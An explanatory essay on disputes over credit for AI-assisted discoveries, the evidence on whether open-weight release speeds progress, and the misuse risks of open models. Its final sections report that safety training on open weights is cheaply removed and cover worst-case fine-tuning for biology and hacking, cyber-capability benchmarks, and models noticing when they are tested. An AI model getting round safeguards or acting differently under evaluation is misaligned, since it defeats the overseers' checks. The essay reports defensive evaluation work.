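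The paper's statement of who did what offers a basis for choosing Jumper and Hassabis, because it lists them as leading the research. It credits Hassabis, Richard Evans, Andrew Senior and Koray Kavukcuoglu with conceiving the AlphaFold project, and Jumper, Evans and Senior with the idea of one network that goes all the way from sequence to structure. Evans and Senior are the only people credited with both ideas, and neither shared the prize.

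The choice therefore seems to have recognised leadership at least as much as ideas. Hassabis also headed the company that chose the problem and paid for several years of work on it. The limit of three may not explain the choice, because the 2023 Breakthrough Prize for AlphaFold went to the same two men, and that prize has gone to physics collaborations with more than a thousand members. Leading a large team is a real contribution, but the prize makes it easy to mistake AlphaFold 2 for the invention of two people, and a count of small-group breakthroughs based on prizes would wrongly include it.

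### Stable Diffusion

The creators of Stable Diffusion disagreed publicly within weeks of its release in August 2022. The method came from a 2021 paper by Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Björn Ommer. Their group had moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich, and Esser had joined Runway, a video software company.

Earlier diffusion models removed noise directly from the pixels. The five authors first used another network to compress each picture, ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, and then turned the result back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and its compressed version contains 16,384, or 48 times fewer. This reduction made it possible to run a good image generator on a gaming computer.

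Rombach and Esser led the development of the released model. Stability AI, a London start-up, donated the computing time, which was 150,000 hours on A100 chips according to the documentation. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, estimated its market price at $600,000. The training images came from the LAION dataset, and an encoder from OpenAI's CLIP model turned users' descriptions into numbers.

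The press often described Stable Diffusion as Stability AI's model, and the company did little to discourage this. In October 2022 Runway released version 1.5 on its own. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, saying that Runway had leaked its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, that the licence allowed the release, and that Stability AI had donated the computing power. Stability AI withdrew the request.

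The dispute over Stable Diffusion was about whether a company that pays for a training run can call the model its own. Nobody seriously disputed who had done what. In the terms that many journals now use, the five authors supplied the methodology, Stability AI the resources and LAION the data. The researchers have the strongest claim to the idea, but without Stability AI and LAION they might have had only a promising paper. LAION's volunteers got far less public credit than Stability AI or Runway, and the people who had made the billions of pictures got almost none. Some artists and the photo agency Getty Images later sued Stability AI over the use of their work.

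Stable Diffusion only partly supports the claim about small groups. Five people devised the method at a university, though one of them also worked at a start-up. Turning it into a widely used model required an outside donor and an open dataset, and the donor received most of the fame.

### Two papers three hours apart

AI systems now contribute ideas and proofs as well as computing, which makes it harder to identify what the human researchers contributed. In 2026, two teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to solve the same problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart, according to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, was on one team, and Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of UCLA were on the other.

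The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state that an eavesdropper cannot split into two copies that both reveal the message once the key is known. The teams took different approaches and are considering a joint paper.

Simultaneous discovery usually suggests that the necessary knowledge was widely available. In this case, the same model may have contained much of it. Ananth told reporters that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. If many researchers do this on the day a stronger model comes out, the order of submission will mostly reflect who asked first. The different approaches suggest that the researchers still influenced the result, but separating their contributions from the model's would require the records of both conversations.

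### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had asked its agents to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and chose the 20 most compelling. Beside the gene for one of them, an agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA that resembles the arrangement in CRISPR, the system behind a common gene-editing tool.

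Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and had found the same pattern more than a year earlier. They had not published it, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it key findings. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

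Whether Mestre was first and whether Claude learned from him are separate questions. His group may well have found the pattern earlier, but scientists normally give priority to whoever publishes first, partly because others cannot check an unpublished claim. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no evidence has established that Anthropic trained Claude on his work. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research identified the enzyme and claims credit only for recognizing the pattern beside it.

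Anthropic called the discovery "Claude-led" and said its scientists had given only high-level direction, but the scientists chose the enzyme family and ran the laboratory experiments. The dispute is over credit for a discovery that may turn out to be minor, because nobody has yet shown what the discovered system does or whether it can edit genes.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

A similar argument had begun two weeks earlier over a far more famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity,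 had released AI-assisted proofs of breakdown for related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI's staff suggested different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents to the most promising one and passed useful results between groups.

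Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the new model had learned from them, though he said he did not know. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* points out that OpenAI trains on conversations from individual accounts unless users opt out.

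Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had privately pressed him to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement, and it recognises the pair's priority for the Euler equations with an outside force.

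People disagree much less about who had the underlying idea. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called those two the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said much the same in his announcement. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also traces OpenAI's proof to a closely related strategy, which it credits to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

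Two mathematicians supplied a strategy, another pair used AI tools to extend it, and a company with thousands of agents went further within days. Small groups were still essential, but the company could benefit from their work without seeing their drafts, because a rumour that someone had succeeded was enough to make an expensive attempt seem worthwhile.

In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 prediction about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He built on a 1969 proof of a simpler related statement. One step of that proof does not work for ordinary whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

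The release was a program of some 17 million lines for Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. The proof is correct, but its only human author could not at first explain all of it. Checking is also incomplete in other cases. When Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same conjecture in complexity theory on 23 November, only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements in Anthropic's paper matched the mathematical claims, according to the paper.

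### Authorship rules and proposals

Under the rules that most major journals adopted in 2023, Claude could not be Alpöge's co-author. *Nature* ruled that January that a language model cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and that researchers must disclose their use of one. *Science* and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position on authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to do four things:

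1. make a substantial contribution to the research;
2. help write or revise the paper;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for it.

An AI system can now arguably do the first two, but nobody can hold it accountable for an error. The rule protects readers by ensuring that a person is responsible for answering questions. It is less useful to historians, because an author who designed every step and one who typed in a problem can end up with the same byline.

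In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference required an AI system as first author and asked the human authors to state how much of the work the AI had done. Another proposal, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, extends contributor roles by having authors list the tasks they gave to an AI tool while remaining responsible for all of them. This seems more practical than making the system an author, but it depends on honest reporting. Authors have a reason to exaggerate their own part, while a company that sells the system has a reason to exaggerate what the AI did.

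Mathematicians also want better acknowledgement of earlier human work. According to Clubic, signatories of the Leiden Declaration, including mathematicians from Cambridge, Oxford, Columbia and ETH Zurich, warn that AI developers do not always identify the research behind their systems' proofs. Tao (2026) announced a separate declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the medallists are more concerned about understanding than credit. They regard solving problems as a means to insight, and fear that a race between companies will produce answers without it.

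Publishing prompts and full records of the agents' work would settle some disputes over how much direction people gave. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts for its enzyme search, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. Such records would not show what a model had learned beforehand. Mestre and Buckmaster cannot check whether their drafts influenced a model, because the companies keep the training data private. An independent auditor with access to that data could search for the drafts without making anyone's conversations public.

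## Whether open release speeds AI progress

Open records would settle some disputes over credit, but people who favour open release usually defend it on the ground that it speeds up progress. Their argument has four premises:

1. Release lowers the cost of further work.
2. The further work is more varied than it would be if one company controlled the starting point.
3. The results feed back into the most capable systems.
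4. The results would not have come otherwise, or would have come later.

If only the first two premises hold, release gives more people good tools but does not advance the frontier of research. If the fourth is false, release gets credit for progress that would have happened without it. No developer has run an experiment that gives a model's weights to randomly chosen researchers and withholds them from others, so the best evidence on the first two premises comes from biology, where outside events opened up some research materials but not others.

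### Access to engineered mice

Biologists study disease in mice with altered genes. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them. The Onco technique inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer, and Cre-lox switches off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's licence required laboratories to report progress every year, limited how they shared mice with colleagues and gave DuPont part of the revenue from any resulting product. A laboratory could try to engineer its own mouse to avoid these terms, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

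The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then negotiated free access for academics to Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and to Onco mice a year later. According to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*, DuPont could still profit from commercial applications.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) used these agreements to separate the effect of openness from the quality of the mice. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so citations roughly measure its use. The study covered 2,638 mice, of which 212 came under the agreements. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, made with a technique that the University of Utah had patented but let everyone use. If demand for all engineered mice was growing, citations to both groups should have risen together, and any extra rise for DuPont's mice would be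 due to the agreements.

Suppose that citations to the comparison mice rise from 10 to 12 a year and those to DuPont's mice from 10 to 14.5. The effect of openness is then

(14.5 / 10) / (12 / 10) ≈ 1.21

or about 21 percent, which is also what the researchers found after adjusting for each paper's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year. The effect grew from 15 percent in the first few years to 32 percent in 2004–2006.

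The extra citations came disproportionately from newcomers. For Cre-lox mice, citations by senior scientists who had never cited the paper before rose by 25 percent, while those by earlier users did not rise. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and had more subject keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse. This directly supports the second premise. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that openness did not reduce the number of new engineered mice, so free access did not deter scientists from making them.

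The estimate has two weaknesses. Citations to Onco mice had begun to rise before the agreement. Also, if some scientists switched from knock-out mice to DuPont's, citations in the comparison group would fall and the estimate would overstate the gain to science.

### Celera's gene data

A restriction on data can have a similar effect even if it is brief. In 2001 the private company Celera published a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, but users had to agree not to redistribute them, and companies needed a licence to sell products based on them. Celera lost control over each gene when the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

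Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed what scientists did with these genes until 2009, and made three comparisons.

She first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 later publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others. Companies and hospitals had developed diagnostic tests for 3.0 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others. But the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical interest, so Celera's may have been less promising to begin with.

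Her second comparison avoids this problem by following the same gene over time. Publications rose in the first year after Celera's control ended and stayed higher. Her third and cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes, comparing the 1,047 that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research on the genes did not predict the year in which they became public, so the timing was close to random. Publications on the later group soon caught up, but knowledge of how those genes affect health remained about a year behind.

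Williams estimates the overall loss at 20 to 30 percent of later research and product development. She cautions that science as a whole may have lost less if scientists who avoided Celera's genes worked on others instead. She also notes that Celera may have entered the race only because it expected to control its data for a while. Its entry probably sped up the public project, so the prospect of temporary secrecy could have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner.

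Other kinds of control, such as patents, seem to matter less. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that, on average, the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later work. Later work may therefore depend more on access to a material and the contract attached to it than on who legally owns the material.

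### What carries over to AI

Releasing a model's weights, like freeing the mice, removes limits on research for everyone at once. Researchers can pay to use a closed model, but they cannot examine its internals, and the developer's terms usually forbid using its answers to train a competing model. It is reasonable to expect newcomers and a wider range of projects to follow a release, as they did with the mice.

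The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. A mouse stays useful for decades, and the gain from open access to one was largest after more than four years. A language model goes out of date much sooner. Mice are also cheap to keep compared with the chips a large model needs. Murray's group and Williams measured papers and diagnostic tests, which are closer to the second sense of progress, what everyone can use, than to the performance of the world's best system. Neither study provides much evidence about the third premise.

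### The release of DeepSeek-R1

The nearest AI equivalent of such an event was on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and they learn to do so largely by trial and error. DeepSeek also published its method, but not its training code or data. The licence let anyone modify the model or train other models on its output.

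The method starts with an ordinary language model, which answers each mathematics or programming question several times. A simple program checks the answers and gives each one a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score that guides training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the answers with positive scores. This training raised the accuracy of the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The finished R1, which also learned from worked examples, reached 79.8 percent.

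Outsiders began copying the method within days. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues spent less than 30 dollars on computing to train a model with 3 billion weights to check its own work in an arithmetic game. Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing code and data. These projects support the first premise, although training a model on one game is much easier than reproducing R1.

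A larger replication showed how much the published method left out. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied it to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Their first attempt scored 30 percent on the AIME, compared with the 47 percent DeepSeek had reported from the same starting point. They reached 50 percent after several changes to the training procedure, and released their code and data as *DAPO* in March 2025. The same month, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the method penalised long wrong answers too lightly, and that some base models already checked their own work before this training. Within two months of the release, outsiders had repaired the method and corrected part of the explanation for why it worked.

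Counts of derived models are weaker evidence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, counted more than 500 models derived from R1 in the first week, but many were probably compressed copies for smaller machines. If DeepSeek had kept R1 private, the researchers who adapted it might have adapted another model instead, just as some users of the freed mice may have switched from other mice.

The release also made other developers more willing to publish their models openly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's example. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a motive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release, and in August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

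Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open weights, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Epoch AI notes, however, that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Alibaba had also begun to keep more of its models closed.

R1 also put pressure on competitors. Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, but it had announced that timing in December, so it is hard to tell how much R1 sped up any release.

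### Whether public work reaches the leading systems

Closed developers rarely say which public methods they use, so evidence for the third premise usually emerges by accident. OpenAI states in its documentation for gpt-oss that the model handles long texts with YaRN, the method that began on hobbyists' forums. Without that release, outsiders could not have confirmed that the company used YaRN. But gpt-oss was well behind OpenAI's best models at the time, and the company may use a different method in those. Moonshot's use of Muon is a clearer case of public work entering a large model, but Moonshot releases its own weights, so the case doesn't show what closed developers do.

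Still, the leading companies probably use free improvements too. Epoch AI points out that they follow the academic literature and hire from universities, and that a company with more compute can copy one with less as easily as the reverse. The third premise is therefore probably true, but it does not favour small groups. If one developer has ten times as much compute as another, it keeps that advantage when both adopt the same method, and methods like the transformer benefit the larger developer more.

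A common objection is that closed laboratories draw on public research while publishing less of their own than they once did. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in detail in 2020, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and compute. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. If this continues, the public stock of methods will grow more slowly, even if each release is as useful as before.

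Some people also cite a study of AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least a billion dollars, but it is weaker evidence for the objection than the examples from OpenAI and DeepMind. Empirical Health reports that John Ioannidis and colleagues examined 317 unicorns and found that more than half had no qualifying scientific output. Empirical Health concludes that the big laboratories publish less than they once did, but a count taken at one time cannot show a decline, and most of the 317 are probably not big laboratories. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may never have had research to publish. The result also depends on what qualifies as scientific output. DeepSeek put out its R1 method as a technical report months before a journal published it, so a count limited to journals and conferences can miss important work.

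### Copying without a release

The fourth premise is the weakest, because other researchers often reproduce an advance that its developers have kept to themselves. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but did not release the code until July 2021. By then a team led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. They had little information besides a conference talk and a short summary.

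Epoch AI describes this as a small team of academics getting "pretty close" within seven months. The paper has more than 30 authors, though many supplied test cases rather than working on the network. Epoch AI compares such results to the four-minute mile, because others may put in the effort once they know something is possible, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem.

Openness may still have mattered to RoseTTAFold, because Baker's team trained it on the public Protein Data Bank and DeepMind's talk had disclosed part of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. OpenFold, which matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy, came out in 2022, after its creators had been able to study DeepMind's code and detailed paper. Releasing the code and paper seems to have made an exact copy easier, though a rough one was possible without them.

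Reasoning models spread in much the same way. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, but hid the model's reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek and Alibaba showed their own reasoning models that November, and Google followed in December. With R1, DeepSeek was thus copying an idea that OpenAI had kept closed. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

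At least three companies besides OpenAI could build a reasoning model before R1's weights were public, so the release cannot explain why leading systems gained reasoning abilities. It helped people outside those companies much more, by giving them a working model and a method they could test on small models.

Developers also have to experiment to make a copied idea work. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If they could get complete instructions from published research and rival companies' hints, they would need far fewer experiments.

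### Distillation

Developers can also learn from a model itself without seeing its weights. In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its original form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token v:

L = −Σ_v p_teacher(v) · log p_student(v)

Companies do not usually release all these probabilities for closed models, so developers normally collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them. Strictly speaking, this is a different method, but it is also called distillation.

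DeepSeek did this with R1 and several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | GPQA (difficult science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
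| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek had also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, and it reached only 47 percent, the score ByteDance's team later tried to match. Learning from a stronger model therefore worked much better, and it took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. For a 32-billion-weight student, that comes to 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute behind R1. Distillation takes this little compute only if somebody else has already trained both R1 and Qwen.

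Distillation weakens the case for open release, because it works on closed models too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI says that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. An open model is still a better teacher in some respects, because its developer can permit distillation, as DeepSeek did, and cannot cut off access or hide the reasoning.

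Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Small student models lose a lot of ability, and they often do worse on questions outside the tests they trained for. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task also has to do its own trial-and-error training. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up with the teacher model, so it spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones.

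### The open-model lag

All these routes help explain why open-weight models stay fairly close behind closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models took an average of three months to catch up to a level closed models had already reached. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months.

Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Models rarely take all the same tests, so a plain average would be unfair. The index instead assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

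expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results, and sets the scale so that GPT-5 is at 150. In 2026 the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

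The open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6's predecessor, K2.5, came out three months before it and scored 148.2, a level GPT-5 had passed almost six months before K2.5. Both delays are longer than the four-month average, so the measured delay depends on how one matches the models. The scores are also uncertain, and the range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

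Other measures produce broadly similar estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, though it was still 9 points below the best closed model. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a test on assembling IKEA furniture, and it is also longer than average for cyber capability.

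A short lag between closed and open models does not show that open release speeds progress at the frontier. If public research saved every developer two months, open and closed models would both arrive two months earlier, and the lag would still be four months. It would also be four months if public research helped nobody at the frontier and open developers copied closed models at a steady pace.

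The lag is better evidence of what people outside the leading companies can use, but it understates how far behind they are, because the best open-weight models are too big for most people to run themselves. Kimi K2's trillion weights fill about a terabyte at one byte each, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that do fit on such a card matched the frontier within a year or less. A group that relies on its own desktop hardware may therefore be closer to a year behind than to four months.

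## Whether open release spreads the risks of capable AI

If open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, they gain the closed models' dangerous abilities just as quickly. People who want to restrict release point out that a developer who publishes weights cannot recall them, stop others from removing the safeguards or monitor how people use the model. This matters little if the model is harmless, so the case for restriction also depends on whether the model gives people real help in causing serious harm, and whether attackers gain more from it than defenders do.

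### What a developer gives up

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online within about a week, and Meta could not get the copies back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this permanence among five properties that set open models apart. The others are wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run a model on one's own hardware, and the developer's inability to monitor its use.

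Permanence also has advantages. A scientist who publishes a result about a closed model may be unable to repeat the experiment after the company retires it, and a business that builds on a closed model has to accept whatever changes the company makes. But if someone discovers a dangerous ability after an open release, the developer can do little more than warn people.

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually remove its safety training at little cost. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can also weaken some closed models when the company lets them fine-tune. But a company that runs its own model can also screen requests, ban accounts and fix weaknesses it learns of.

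Another answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that removing the safety training gives access to less of it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, some of them from EleutherAI, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. To filter the text, they used a keyword search to find suspicious documents and a small language model to classify them. These two steps together added less than 1 percent to the computing.

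The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and the team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pre-training.

However, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so a group with more data and computing power might still succeed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. And filtering suits biology better than hacking, because much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts, while hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

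Use of open models can be partly monitored. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. Kapoor and colleagues note that these companies know which models they are running and could work with developers to look for misuse. This would probably catch careless users, but a determined group can avoid it by installing the model on rented servers. Running a model privately also allows a hospital to analyse patient records without sending them to an outside company.

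### Measuring the added risk

A model can help a criminal without making a crime more likely, if a search engine would have helped just as much. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on marginal risk, the amount by which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models and existing technology. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, also sets out:

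1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of how much the release would add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose 20 attacks of some kind succeed each year with existing tools, and an open model would raise the number to 30. If the model also helped defenders stop a fifth of those 30, then 24 would succeed, and the marginal risk would be four attacks a year. Someone who stopped at the fourth step, before accounting for the help to defenders, would put it at ten, and someone who counted every attack that used the model might put it higher.

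Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. A chatbot that explains a dangerous procedure, for example, adds little if a library book explains it as well. The gap in the evidence was a reason to do better studies, and it did not establish that release was safe. (Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and EleutherAI.)

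OpenAI attempted such a comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed that an attacker might have OpenAI's own skill and equipment, and fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which a player must break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text.

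The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release would not add much to what attackers could already do.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a standard that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. OpenAI did ask outside experts, including the evaluation organisation METR, to review its methods, but the company made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have since appeared. That does not refute OpenAI's conclusion, because OpenAI assumed in its test that attackers would remove the safeguards.

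The changing baseline is a problem for marginal risk in general. In the example above, each release adds four successful attacks to the 20 that would have happened anyway. If five developers release models in turn and each compares its model with the latest public one, all five can call the increase small, even though the total will have doubled to 40. A fixed limit on the total would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the limit.

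A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues point out that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. They propose predefined triggers for a new evaluation of what has changed.

### The case of cyberattacks

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that models for finding software flaws added little risk, partly because attackers and defenders already had automated tools for this. These models have since improved so much that applying the six steps now leads to a less reassuring conclusion.

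A criminal gang may have money and servers but nobody able to write an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take over a computer. Intelligence services already employ people who can, so a model mainly saves them time. Without an open model, the gang can buy an exploit, reuse a published one or try to get help from a closed model, though the company may notice and ban the gang. The gang's targets can install updates, watch their networks for intruders and pay researchers to report flaws, but many do these things slowly or not at all.

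How much an open model adds to the risk depends partly on how far it is behind closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

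One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for people with little security knowledge to problems that usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test used simulated company networks. In the main one, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that did well on them might still fail against a well-protected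 company.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one network run cost about 85 dollars with either version of Opus, 46 with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang that can tolerate many failures may care more about price than about a few months' delay. The US counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put GLM-5.2's overall abilities close to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months.

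AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The next Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, seems to have repeated it for at least one skill. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

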